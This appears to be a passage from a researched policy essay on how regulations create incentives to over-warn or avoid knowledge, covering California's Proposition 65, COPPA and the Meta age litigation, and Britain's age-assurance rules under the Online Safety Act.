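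The agency also sent businesses 40 letters between January 2019 and March 2023 asking what their warnings were about. Of these, 33 went to users of the short form. Some businesses never replied, and most did not identify any exposure that probably needed a warning. The agency doesn't describe the 40 as a random sample, and it may have chosen the businesses whose warnings looked oddest, so the result can't be used to estimate the share of all warnings that are needless. It does show that the practice exists and that businesses often can't justify a warning when the state asks.

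Since 1 January 2025, the short-form warning has had to name at least one chemical for each type of harm. Businesses can use the old version until 1 January 2028 and can sell products made and labelled before then until stock runs out, according to OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024). Online retailers that receive a new warning from a manufacturer during the transition have 60 days to update their pages. Manufacturers again complained about space, but the text grows only from 2–5 words to 8–14.

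OEHHA expects some businesses to discover that they have no exposure to warn about once they have to name a chemical. This is plausible, because the new rule makes it harder to warn without knowing anything about the product. But a business could still name a likely chemical without testing for it. Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) already treats the choice of chemical as strategic. It says that naming lead may attract enforcers who specialise in heavy metals, while naming an obscure chemical may lead to accusations that the company is hiding a worse one.

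It is not yet clear whether the reform has reduced over-warning. Businesses can lawfully keep using the old label for another year. The effect will also be hard to measure, because no public agency counts the warnings they post.

### Whether anyone heeds them

When Proposition 65 was new, the economist Kip Viscusi tested its warnings on consumers and found that they overreacted. They treated the notices like the Surgeon General's warnings on tobacco, although the risk behind a Proposition 65 warning can be as low as one in 100,000 over a lifetime. Viscusi objects that the same words cover chewing tobacco and almost harmless products, so consumers can't tell which is which.

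In a 2015 survey for OEHHA, 66% of respondents found a warning that named specific chemicals more helpful than one that referred to chemicals in general. The most common reason was that they felt better able to make an informed choice. This supports the reform of the short-form warning, but people who prefer a label may not read it when they shop.

Neither study tested people who had already walked past hundreds of these signs. Warning fatigue, the tendency to stop noticing warnings that are everywhere, is more a reasonable guess about Californians than a measured result. Letters to OEHHA suggest that responses vary. A shop worker described some customers as numb to the labels and others as frustrated that nobody could tell them more. In April 2023 the agency had 440 public inquiries about the warnings. Of the consumers who wrote, 79% wanted more information about a specific product, and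 in two-thirds of those cases the warning had not named a chemical.

Michael Barsa, who teaches environmental law at Northwestern University, argues that consumers needn't understand the risk for the law to work. If they are afraid to buy the product, he says, the manufacturer will remove the chemical. His argument allows for the fact that the label tells people very little, but it relies on warnings staying rare enough to frighten them.

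### Acrylamide and free speech

A warning that overstates a risk may also violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make businesses say things. American courts are most willing to accept required statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Food companies have argued that the cancer warning for acrylamide is neither.

Acrylamide forms when people fry or roast starchy foods such as potatoes. California listed it as a carcinogen in 1990, based on animal studies. Research on people who eat it has not found a consistent link with cancer. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued the state in 2019, and in March 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a temporary ban on new lawsuits over acrylamide in food. The court reasoned that ordinary readers would take the warning's phrase "known to cause cancer" to mean that the food causes cancer in humans,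 which scientists dispute. In May 2025 a federal district court ruled that the required cancer warning was unconstitutional and made the ban permanent. Another federal judge had blocked the warning for the weedkiller glyphosate on similar grounds in 2020.

The rulings protect consumers from a misleading statement, but they also remove a threat that had led companies to change their products. OEHHA's *Proposition 65* (2025) records that a 2008 settlement with the state Attorney General led companies including Frito-Lay and Heinz to reduce acrylamide in potato chips and french fries. Whether that made anyone healthier depends on the same disputed science. The free-speech argument is weaker for chemicals such as lead, where the evidence of harm to people is much stronger.

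### The companies that removed the chemical

The acrylamide case is one of many in which companies changed a product. OEHHA also credits Proposition 65 with helping to reduce lead in calcium antacids and arsenic in bottled water, and to end the use of lead foil on wine bottles. A 2006 settlement with PepsiCo eliminated lead from the painted labels of soft drinks imported from Mexico.

Polsky and Schwarzman argue that the law's effects go well beyond lawsuits. They trace later regulation of lead weights for balancing car wheels directly to activity under Proposition 65. Other state programmes have borrowed the law's list of chemicals instead of spending years compiling their own. Companies also use the list to get reluctant suppliers to disclose their ingredients. Polsky and Schwarzman acknowledge that their article is deliberately one-sided, because they wanted to balance a debate that had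 focused on the law's costs.

The best evidence on what companies do in private comes from Jennifer Ohayon's 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. The Silent Spring Institute, the non-profit research organisation where she works, summarised the findings in *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). In the interviews, 25 people (78%) said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 81% said they used the law's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law also led to changes in products they sold outside California.

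Many companies went further than the law required. The Food Packaging Forum reports in *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* that 41% of interviewees eliminated a chemical when they could have reduced it to just below the threshold. One reason was that they could not tell what concentration in a product would correspond to the official daily dose, and they feared lawsuits if they guessed wrong. The same uncertainty that leads a soap maker to label everything can lead a larger company to remove the chemical. Ohayon found that the strongest motive was reluctance to print the word "cancer" on a product. For these companies S is large, as in the earlier floor cleaner example, where many buyers mind the warning.

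The sample probably makes the law look more effective than it is across all businesses. It included top-earning brands and leading makers of "green" cleaning products, according to the Scientific American article *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them*. Big brands have staff who can test ingredients and press suppliers to change them, and green brands would lose more than most from a cancer warning. A small importer of kitchen utensils has neither those resources nor that incentive. Anonymity may have made the interviewees more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking their accounts against their products.

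The California Breast Cancer Research Program and donors to the Silent Spring Institute paid for the study, and one of Ohayon's two co-authors, Claudia Polsky, used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for the state. People who have worked on a law for years may be more inclined to think it works. That doesn't make the interviews unreliable, and even a large bias probably wouldn't account for a result of 25 out of 32. The interviews show that a substantial group of large companies reformulated because of the law, but not how large that group is or whether the replacements are safer.

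### What blood and urine samples show

If companies removed enough of a chemical, there should be less of it in people. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for such declines in a federal health survey that takes blood and urine samples from Americans every year. They followed 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016, though some had data for only part of that period. California had listed 11 of the chemicals before the survey data began, and it listed 11 more during the period and four afterwards. The other 11 were unlisted, and some of those were possible substitutes for listed chemicals.

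For the 11 chemicals that California listed during the period, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Their model, slightly simplified, is

ln(C) = a + q·P + j·CA + r·(P × CA) + controls

where C is the concentration in a person's sample, P is 1 from the year of listing onwards and 0 before it, and CA is 1 for Californians. The controls include age, sex, income and ethnicity. The number q gives the change after listing for people outside California, and r gives the extra change for Californians. If the law had reduced exposure only in California, r would be clearly negative.

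Average concentrations of bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of some plastics and of the coating on till receipts, were about 39% lower outside California after listing (q was estimated at −0.5). The estimate of r was 0.1, with a margin of error that included zero, so BPA fell in California too, but there was no sign that it fell faster there. No other chemical in the group had a statistically significant difference between California's average change and the rest of the country's either.

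This could mean that Proposition 65 had no effect, or that it worked everywhere, since companies that reformulate usually do so nationwide. In the second case, people in Ohio benefited too, so comparing them with Californians would not reveal the law's success. The design is good at detecting local effects, such as Californians avoiding products with warnings.

The national trends don't settle the question, because most of the chemicals declined whether or not California had listed them:

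| Group | Chemicals that declined |
|---|---|
| Listed before the survey data began | 8 of 11 |
| Listed during the period | 6 of 11 |
| Not listed by 2016 | 11 of 15 |

The unlisted group did slightly better. It includes parabens, which are preservatives that consumers had campaigned against, and PFOS, a persistent industrial chemical whose median level fell 77% before California listed it. The survey mostly covers chemicals that already worry public-health officials, so manufacturers had several reasons to abandon them. Federal rules, lawsuits elsewhere and bad publicity could all have contributed.

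Another weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that its model includes no underlying time trend. If a chemical was already declining, the estimated effect of listing will include some of that decline. The error can also go the other way. For DiNP, a phthalate that California listed in 2013, the model shows an increase after listing. But the year-by-year data show that DiNP rose until about 2012 and then fell, dropping 65% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys. The average after listing was higher only because levels were so low in the earliest years.

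Knox and colleagues are most confident about DEHP, another phthalate. After California listed it as a reproductive hazard in 2003, enforcers brought widely publicised lawsuits, companies settled by agreeing to reformulate their products, and levels of DEHP in people fell. The lawsuits and settlements document a link between the listing and the changes to products, which the statistics alone don't provide. But California also restricted some uses of DEHP directly, so the fall can't be attributed to the warning duty alone.

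### From BPA to BPS

The same data suggest that some companies practised substitution, replacing a regulated chemical with a similar one that the rule did not cover. In three cases a listed chemical declined while a close relative increased:

| Listed chemical | What happened to it | Close relative | What happened to the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHP (2003) | Fell after listing | DiNP | Rose until about 2012, then fell after California listed it in 2013 |
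| DnBP (2005) | Fell after listing | DiBP, unlisted | Median rose 240% between 2001–02 and 2015–16 |
| BPA (2013) | Median fell 15% between 2013–14 and 2015–16 | Bisphenol S (BPS), then unlisted | Median rose 20% over the same period |

These pairs are better evidence that the list mattered than the general decline is. A consumer campaign against all phthalates would not explain why one fell while a similar one rose. But bad publicity about BPA in particular, or rules in other places, could still have pushed manufacturers to BPS. The BPS figures also come from only two rounds of the survey, which did not measure BPS before 2013. Because the two percentages start from different amounts, they don't show whether people's total exposure to bisphenols rose or fell.

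A company that switches from BPA to BPS no longer has to warn about BPA, and it can truthfully print "BPA-free" on the package. The switch achieves what the drafters wanted only if BPS is harmless, and California concluded that it isn't. The state listed BPS for harm to female reproduction at the end of 2023, with warnings required from the end of 2024, and added harm to male reproduction in January 2025.

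Nearly a fifth of the notices that private enforcers sent in 2025 concerned BPS. Many of these were about till receipts, because paper manufacturers had replaced BPA with BPS in the coating. The shops that handed out the receipts had mostly not chosen the chemical and may have thought they were buying safer paper.

California eventually listed the substitute, BPS, but it took about a decade, during which Proposition 65 did not require companies to tell anyone about it. Listing chemicals one at a time will always give manufacturers the opportunity to switch to an unlisted substitute without having to disclose it. Some of Ohayon's interviewees said they try to anticipate new listings and reformulate early, which reduces the problem among companies that do so. Listing a whole family of chemicals would reduce it further, but would also require warnings about members that may be harmless.

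### Enforcement as a business

Private enforcers sent 4,142 notices of violation in 2023 and 5,398 in 2024, an increase of 30%. The number of notices is a poor measure of public protection, because enforcers earn money from penalties and legal fees whether or not anyone's exposure falls. Notices and settlements are also proxies, which enforcers can produce without serving the law's purpose.

The Los Angeles Times calculated that businesses paid more than $300 million in settlements between 2000 and 2020, nearly three-quarters of it in lawyers' fees. Some of those settlements changed very little. A $100,000 agreement over lead in salsa changed the serving size on the label from a tablespoon to a teaspoon, which lowered the calculated exposure per serving without removing the lead or requiring a warning. A plumbing company agreed to pay an enforcer's lawyer nearly $15,000 without promising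 to change its dryer hoses, and the parties withdrew the deal only after the Attorney General objected.

In the newspaper's most detailed example, an enforcer accused more than three dozen tea companies in 2016 of failing to warn about lead. Small companies quickly settled by promising to keep lead close to zero or post a warning. Nineteen others, led by Starbucks, went to court and then negotiated a limit ten times higher than the one in the early settlements. The Attorney General, who had access to the enforcer's confidential test results, told the judge that 15 of the 19 had never exceeded the new limit. Those 15 could therefore keep selling the same tea. The judge approved the settlement anyway, with $480,000 for the enforcer's law firm and $105,000 in penalties, of which the enforcer kept a quarter.

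The enforcer then accused three more tea companies, which also wanted to settle, although their tea already met the limit. Two offered $58,500 each. This time the judge dismissed the cases. The companies' lawyer said that even meritless claims are often too expensive to fight, and that a settlement would have protected the companies from another lawsuit over the same issue. The enforcer's lawyer maintained that tea at the agreed limit could still exceed the Proposition 65 threshold and that he had been prepared to prove it at trial.

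A court normally relies on the two sides to expose each other's weak arguments. In these cases both sides wanted the judge to approve the deal, and only the Attorney General opposed it. Private enforcement has still had benefits. The same law firm says its work led to the larger public settlements that removed lead from soft-drink bottles. Public prosecutors bring few cases, so without private lawsuits, companies would have faced a much weaker threat in many of the cases where they reformulated their products. It is difficult to keep that threat while making useless settlements less profitable.

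### The 2026 settlement law

California's latest attempt at reform is AB 2577, a bill sponsored by the Attorney General. Until now, a judge could approve a private settlement if any warning complied with the law and the fees and penalty were reasonable, and nobody had to show that the public benefited. In a 2024 case against the tuna company Bumble Bee, the court approved a settlement that the Attorney General argued would let mercury exposure increase without any warning to consumers, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *AB 2577* (2026). A court had also approved an earlier settlement over benzene from propane tanks, although the Attorney General said its warnings would never reach consumers.

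The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to none, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026). It became law on 27 September 2026. From January 2027, a judge must also find that a settlement is in the public interest and provides a public benefit, and the enforcer must supply the evidence. If the Attorney General objects only to the fees, the judge can approve the rest of the settlement and decide the fees separately, so a dispute over lawyers' fees no longer delays a change to the product.

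The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. The version the Assembly analysed in March would have required every settlement over a missing warning to reduce exposure or provide a warning where there was none. In the final text, which CalMatters reproduces under the title *AB 2577* (2026), a settlement that does either is presumed to benefit the public. One that does neither can still win approval if the enforcer persuades the judge that it has some other benefit.

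The salsa agreement, which reduced the serving size but not the lead, would probably have failed the new test. The Starbucks settlement would also have been harder to defend, since most of the companies had nothing to change. But the court presumes a public benefit if a settlement reduces exposure even very slightly or adds a warning. The warning must be one that the law requires, but when both sides want to settle, neither has much reason to prove that the exposure is too low to need one. A company could therefore end a weak claim by adding a needless label, which the court would presume benefits the public.

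AB 2577 applies only to lawsuits. An enforcer who reaches a deal during the 60-day notice period, before filing a suit, must report it to the Attorney General but doesn't need a judge's approval. If judges become stricter, more enforcers may prefer to settle before suing.

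## Children's privacy in the United States: the age box and the rule about knowing

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law of 1998, gives many American websites a reason not to find out how old their users are, much as a California business that puts a warning on everything never has to find out what is in its products. A website must get a parent's consent before collecting data from a user it knows is under 13, but it usually has no such duty if it doesn't know the user is that young.

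### The two triggers

Congress wanted to protect children from predatory marketing and from strangers who might use their details to find them, and to let parents keep the gatekeeping role they had with television. COPPA therefore requires the companies it covers to tell parents what they collect, get parents' verifiable consent, and let parents review the data, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Personal information includes email addresses and phone numbers, so almost any online account requires some.

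COPPA applies to a company if its service, or part of it, is "directed to children", or if it runs a service for the general public and has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child. Whether a service is directed to children depends on all the circumstances, such as its design and the audience it tries to attract.

The law has affected services for children. A site clearly made for children can't plausibly deny it, so it gains nothing by not asking users' ages. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports that sites such as Club Penguin and Neopets either cut features or set up ways to get parental consent, often through a credit card. A study by the Center for Media Education, a year after the law passed, found that websites were collecting significantly less data about children.

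Services for the general public face looser requirements. American courts distinguish actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which is what a company should have known. Circumstantial evidence can prove actual knowledge. Willful blindness also counts as actual knowledge, but only if the company acted deliberately to avoid learning a fact. FTC guidance doesn't require a general service to investigate its users' ages.

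### Why a service asks once and then stops

Consider an invented photo-sharing app for the general public:

1. If the app admits a ten-year-old who gives her real age, it has actual knowledge. It then needs a system for contacting parents, verifying their consent and handling their requests, and it will lose the families who can't be bothered.
2. The app therefore bans under-13s in its terms of service and asks every new user for a birth date. It turns away the ten-year-old who answers truthfully, so it needs no consent.
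3. The ten-year-old tries again with an earlier birth year. The app's records now show a teenager or an adult, and it collects her data like anyone else's.
4. A second check could reveal that she is a child. The app would then have to close her account or find her parents, and if it did neither, it would have created the evidence against itself.

Self-declaration is an age check that accepts whatever the user enters. It is a weak filter, but it protects the company legally because the child gives the false answer. The company makes no false statement, so this is compliance in form and not fraud. In the earlier cost model, the consent system is F, and the birth-date box costs almost nothing beyond the users it turns away. Unusually, looking harder for children may make an app easier to sue, whereas testing bread for sesame makes a bakery safer from prosecution.

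The ban does keep some children out. The Pew Research Center found in 2011 that 45% of American 12-year-olds who were online used a social network, compared with 82% of 13-year-olds. Some of that jump would probably have happened anyway, since older children use these services more. But a European survey found that under-13s were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the leading one had no age limit. The age box keeps out children who give their real age, but those who lie get in, and the company handles their data as if they were older.

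### The parents who helped

Children often had help with the false birth date. In July 2011 boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents with a child aged 10 to 14 at home. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but the parents reported that 19% of the 10-year-olds, 32% of the 11-year-olds and 55% of the 12-year-olds had an account. Of all the parents, 36% had a child who signed up before 13, including older children who had joined early.

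Whatever the child's age, at least 82% of parents whose children had accounts knew about the sign-up at the time. Of those who knew that their child was joining before 13, 68% helped to create the account. Ignorance of the age limit explains little of this, because 90% of the parents who helped an underage child sign up said that Facebook had a minimum age. But about a third of all parents who knew of a minimum age thought it was a recommendation. When asked why it existed, only two parents mentioned privacy. Most who gave a reason talked about maturity, adult content or predators.

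The researchers drew the sample from an invitation-only online panel and weighted it to match the national population of such parents. Parents couldn't report accounts they didn't know about, so the survey overstates how many parents knew. The error is probably not huge, since children's own answers to Pew gave a similar rate of use among 12-year-olds.

The researchers concluded that COPPA had undermined the parental control it was supposed to create. Companies responded to the law by banning children, and parents who disagreed with the ban could sign their child up only by lying about the child's age. Those parents lost the notices, the access to data and the right of deletion that an honest sign-up would have given them. In *Why Parents Help Tweens Violate Facebook's 13+ Rule*, published in HuffPost, the researchers urged rethinking COPPA's goals instead of imposing more age limits.

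The paper's data support its diagnosis better than its remedy. Although 93% of parents wanted the final say over their own child's access, 89% thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and the average age they proposed was 14.9. When asked to choose, 57% preferred limits on what social networks could collect about children, even if the networks then banned children. Many parents apparently wanted a general rule but also wanted to be able to exempt their own child.

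Under-13 accounts have remained common. Consumer Reports estimated in 2011 that 7.5 million children under 13 had used Facebook in the previous year. In 2025, Jason Nagata and colleagues reported that about 64% of the 11- and 12-year-olds surveyed around 2020 in a large national study used social media. That figure covers several platforms, including YouTube, so it can't be compared directly with the Facebook estimate, but it gives no sign that the age box has become more effective.

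### What the states say Meta knew

In October 2023, 33 state attorneys general sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under COPPA and state consumer laws. A month later they released a version of the complaint with far fewer redactions. Courthouse News reported its main allegations about young children:

- Since early 2019 Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of under-13s on Instagram through a button in the app, and had disabled "only a fraction" of those accounts.
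- An internal report from 2018 put the number of American under-13s on Instagram in 2015 at 4 million, or roughly 30% of all 10- to 12-year-olds.
- Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in an internal chat that tweens wanted access and "they lie about their age to get it now".

The complaint alleged that in 2021 Meta received over 402,000 reports of under-13s on Instagram and disabled about 164,000 accounts for possibly belonging to a child. That is roughly 41 disabled accounts for every 100 reports. The ratio doesn't show exactly what share of reported children kept their accounts, because several people may report the same account and some reports are wrong or malicious.

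Meta replied that the complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents" and said the company had over 30 tools to support teenagers and their parents. It also called age verification a "complex industry challenge", according to NBC Bay Area, and said it would prefer a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval when anyone under 16 downloads an app.

The estimate of 4 million is less legally damaging than it looks because it doesn't identify which accounts belong to children. Meta could accept it and still deny knowing that any particular user was a child. A report about a named account is more specific, but Meta can treat it as an unproven accusation. Most of the later dispute was about when such suspicion becomes knowledge.

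### The evidence in court

After exchanging evidence, both sides asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to decide parts of the case without a trial. Her 29 June ruling, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how Meta handles a suspected child. Meta disables, or "checkpoints," the account until the user proves that they are at least 13. A user who doesn't do so within 30 days loses the account. Meta keeps the data for another 45 days and then takes a further 90 to delete it, so deletion ends about five and a half months after the account is disabled.

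The states argued that Meta knows a user is a child when the user changes their birth date to show an age under 13, or when a human reviewer checkpoints an account after looking at its photos. Meta answered that these are only grounds for suspicion. It tells reviewers to checkpoint accounts when they are unsure. One employee also reported that 70% of accounts whose age was changed to under 13 seemed to be involved in fraud, apparently because the owners wanted incriminating accounts deleted. The judge noted that even if this is true, Meta doesn't claim that fraud explains all of the age changes.

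The argument about linked accounts comes closest to the incentive in the photo app example. The states say that when Meta disabled children's Facebook accounts as underage, it chose in many cases not to act on the Instagram accounts linked to them, and that this was willful blindness. They produced an internal memo from 2020 whose author wrote that Meta had "deprioritized" enforcement against under-13s, that knowing about them without acting put COPPA compliance at risk, and that this "incentivizes not knowing". The author recommended more enforcement through linked accounts, and also wrote that it would be hard to defend matching accounts for advertising but not for managing age.

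Meta countered that linked accounts often belong to different people, such as a parent who monitors a teenager. It also said that when it only infers that two accounts have the same owner, the match is a probability and is often wrong for individual users. This is a reasonable point about any one account, but a less persuasive reason for doing nothing, since a company can ask for proof of age without being certain.

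In the ruling, the judge settled two factual questions and left the decisive ones open:

| Question | Ruling of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does Meta collect personal information from all users, including any who are under 13? | Yes |
| Has Meta given parents notice, obtained their consent or let them review the data, as COPPA requires? | No |
| Are Facebook and Instagram partly directed to children? | For trial |
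| Did Meta have actual knowledge of users under 13, including through willful blindness? | For trial |
| Did Meta train AI models on children's data after identifying the children? | For trial |

As for the second row, Meta had not met COPPA's requirements, but it would have broken the law only if they applied to it. Meta had said, for example, that it hadn't sought consent from the parents of children whom it "does not know exist". In response to the ruling as a whole, Meta told Claims Journal that it strongly disagreed with the allegations and was confident in its evidence (*Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children*, 2026).

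The judge did reject one of Meta's arguments, that COPPA doesn't restrict what a company does with data it collected without knowing the user was a child, even after it finds out. She found this untenable because a company generally has to collect some data before it can tell that a user is a child. Her reading protects children better, but it also means that a company takes on duties towards existing users when it learns that they are children. Unless the courts apply willful blindness strictly, this gives companies more reason to avoid finding out.

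The trial began on 18 August 2026 with the claims of four states, but Meta settled with nearly all the states in the trial's second week, before a jury had answered the open questions (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The judge approved the deal on 26 August. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*). It must also verify or estimate users' ages ("age assurance") to detect under-18s and to find and remove under-13s. An independent auditor will report on its compliance.

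The settlement requires Meta to look for children among its users, where it previously had an incentive not to know about them. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the company has six months to make the product changes, so there are no results to judge yet. Other companies are still under the ordinary COPPA standard, and the case produced no verdict on what that standard requires.

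### Asking the question better

The FTC first tried to improve the age question. Its staff advised sites to ask for age without hinting at which answer would get a child in, and to set a cookie so that a child who was turned away couldn't go back and enter a new date. In 2011, Facebook told children who gave an age under 13 that they were ineligible to sign up, so a persistent child could work out what to change. When the FTC reviewed the rule in 2005, some commenters said that false ages weren't a problem for sites that followed the advice. Others said that children did lie, but offered no data on how often. The agency recommended no particular action on age verification then or in its 2010 review.

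A neutral age question probably stops some casual lying, but it does little when a child has heard from classmates which year to enter, or when the child's mother fills in the form.

The FTC published an amended COPPA rule on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. The amendments require separate parental consent for many disclosures to third parties, forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and add biometric identifiers such as faceprints to the definition of personal information. They also require a neutral age question on "mixed audience" services, which are directed partly to children but mainly to others. The amendments expand the evidence the FTC may consider in deciding whether a service is directed to children, including its marketing plans and the ages of users on similar services, which makes it harder for companies to avoid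 that classification. The FTC did not change the actual-knowledge standard, because Congress had put it in the statute.

Stricter age checks could also conflict with COPPA, because a site that scans a face to check whether the user is a child may be collecting a child's personal information before a parent has consented. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not enforce the rule against general and mixed-audience services that collect data solely to determine age, provided that they use it for nothing else, protect it and delete it promptly. This removes one legal reason not to check, but it doesn't require anyone to check, and a service that finds a child still takes on all the duties it previously avoided.

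### Changing what counts as knowing

A bill in Congress, COPPA 2.0, would change the standard. It would extend protection to teenagers under 17 and cover services with knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which is close to a "should have known" test. A company with a million reports of underage users and software that guesses ages for advertisers would find it much harder to claim ignorance. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3, as part of a package, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

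Another approach is to tell companies their users' ages. Utah passed a law in 2025 that makes app stores verify users' ages, get parental consent for minors and pass the age category to app developers. California's law, also from 2025 and written to take effect in January 2027, requires operating system companies to ask for the user's age during device setup and send each app an age bracket. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. A state can't change the federal definition of knowledge, but a developer that has received an "under 13" signal would struggle in any court to deny knowing the user's age range.

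California's signal is still self-declaration, with a parent answering instead of the child. Parents may lie too, since two-thirds of those in the 2011 survey who knew about an underage sign-up had helped with it. But a false age on a phone affects every app, including those a parent wants to restrict. Parents would also have less reason to lie if services responded to the signal by asking for their consent instead of banning the child.

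### Collecting more data from everyone

Berin Szoka and Adam Thierer, then at a free-market think tank, argued in 2009 that expanding COPPA would be ineffective or even harmful. Their reasons included free speech, the cost of compliance and the technical difficulty of verifying age. They also pointed out that a privacy law would end up making companies collect more data about children. Companies would collect more data about adults too, because a site can't identify children without checking everyone. If a company is liable for what it should have known, its lawyers will tend to recommend checking everybody.

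Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 500,000 are under 13, and it buys a face scan that is right 95% of the time for children and older users alike. The scan catches 475,000 children and misses 25,000. It also wrongly flags 475,000 of the 9.5 million older users. Half of the flags are therefore wrong, and the adults and teenagers wrongly flagged must show an identity document or lose their accounts. The service has scanned 19 older people for every child. It holds, at least briefly, a large collection of faces and documents that thieves would want. People who need anonymity, such as users of a forum on addiction, may stay away.

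The objection is strong for a small forum that collects little more than a username, but weaker for Meta, which already collects an email address or phone number from every account holder, records what users watch and whom they interact with, and matches accounts for advertising. A "should have known" standard could require such a company to use the information it already has before collecting more. If it can tell an advertiser that a user is probably a teenager, it can also use that inference to check whether the user is a child.

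Legislators could write that limit into the standard. The Kids Online Safety Act, part of the same Senate package in 2024, included a clause specifying that it did not require companies to collect age data they weren't already collecting. Cautious companies might still check every user's age, since that would be the easiest defence to explain to a jury. Britain and Australia have gone further than the American proposals by requiring some services to do more than ask users their age.

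## Age checks in Britain and Australia: what happened when the tick-box was ruled out

American law usually excuses a general website that doesn't know a user is a child, but Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires some websites to find out whether a user is a child. Since 25 July 2025, a site where users share pornography has had to use "highly effective" age assurance, and ticking a box or typing a birth date no longer counts.

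Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, gives the fullest account of what happened next in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). The 32 services it examined completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. But late that year, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content online in the past four weeks, compared with 70% in the spring, before the duty began.

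### Who has to check, and how well

The Act counts anyone under 18 as a child. Sites that publish their own pornography have had to check ages since January 2025. For services where users post the content, the duty began that July and covers pornography and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A service that allows such material must use highly effective checks to keep children away from it. A social network that prohibits it must still protect children from harmful posts, but the Act doesn't generally require it to check everyone's age. The Act also doesn't require highly effective checks to enforce a minimum age such as 13, so services can still do that by asking users to enter their birth date.

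Ofcom judges a method by four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy:** it determines ages correctly in laboratory tests.
- **Robustness:** it also does so in real use, including when people try to fool it.
- **Reliability:** it gives reproducible results from trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it avoids bias, such as working worse for some ethnic groups.

Self-declaration can't meet these criteria because its only evidence is the word of the person who wants to get in. Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet them if a service sets them up properly. The last two columns of the table below show how many of the 32 services offered each method and what share of the people who completed it turned out to be 18 or over.

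| Method | How it works | How it can go wrong | Services offering it | Users found to be 18+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from an image of the face | Misjudges people close to 18 | 91% | 58% |
| Photo ID matching | Software compares an identity document with the user's face | Forged documents; adults without ID | 84% | 73% |
| Digital identity service | The user presents a reusable proof of age | Someone else may use the account | 38% | 51% |
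| Credit card | Only adults can hold one in Britain | Borrowed cards; adults without one | 34% | 40% |
| Email-based estimation | A provider looks for traces of the address at banks, utilities and so on | New or borrowed addresses | 22% | 56% |
| Mobile network check | The phone network confirms that an adult has removed its content filter | A parent may have removed it from a child's phone | 9% | 44% |
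| Open banking | The user's bank confirms that they are an adult | Adults without online banking | 6% | 96% |

The last column doesn't show which method is most accurate. A low figure could mean that a method stopped many children or wrongly rejected many adults, and people who choose to log in to their bank are probably adults anyway. Ofcom didn't publish the share of children each method let through, which is the error rate that matters most for the Act's purpose.

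Facial estimation, the most common method, has an obvious weakness near the age limit. Suppose that a program's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The chance that someone of age a passes a threshold T is then 1 − Φ((T − a)/3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| True age | Passes at 18 | Passes at 21 | Passes at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
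| 15 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

This is why Ofcom recommends a "challenge age", an idea borrowed from shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Users whose estimated age is below 21, for example, have to prove their age another way. The drawback is that most 20-year-olds must then show a document or give up. Just under two-thirds of the services that used facial estimation had set a challenge age, most often 21. Ofcom also wants "liveness detection", which checks that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph.

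### What pornography sites did

Many large sites complied. In June 2026, Ofcom found checks on all of Britain's ten most popular pornography sites and on 64 of the top 100, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors. But the count for the top 100 had been falling since January, because sites without checks were becoming popular enough to enter the ranking. About 90% of higher-traffic sites had checks, compared with at most a quarter of lower-traffic ones.

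The checks are cheap. The median cost was about 6 pence each, or around £60,000 for a million people, and setting up the system typically cost tens of thousands of pounds. Losing visitors is a bigger problem for sites. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the duty began. In a closer comparison of 58 sites, traffic fell sharply at those that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable at those that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000.

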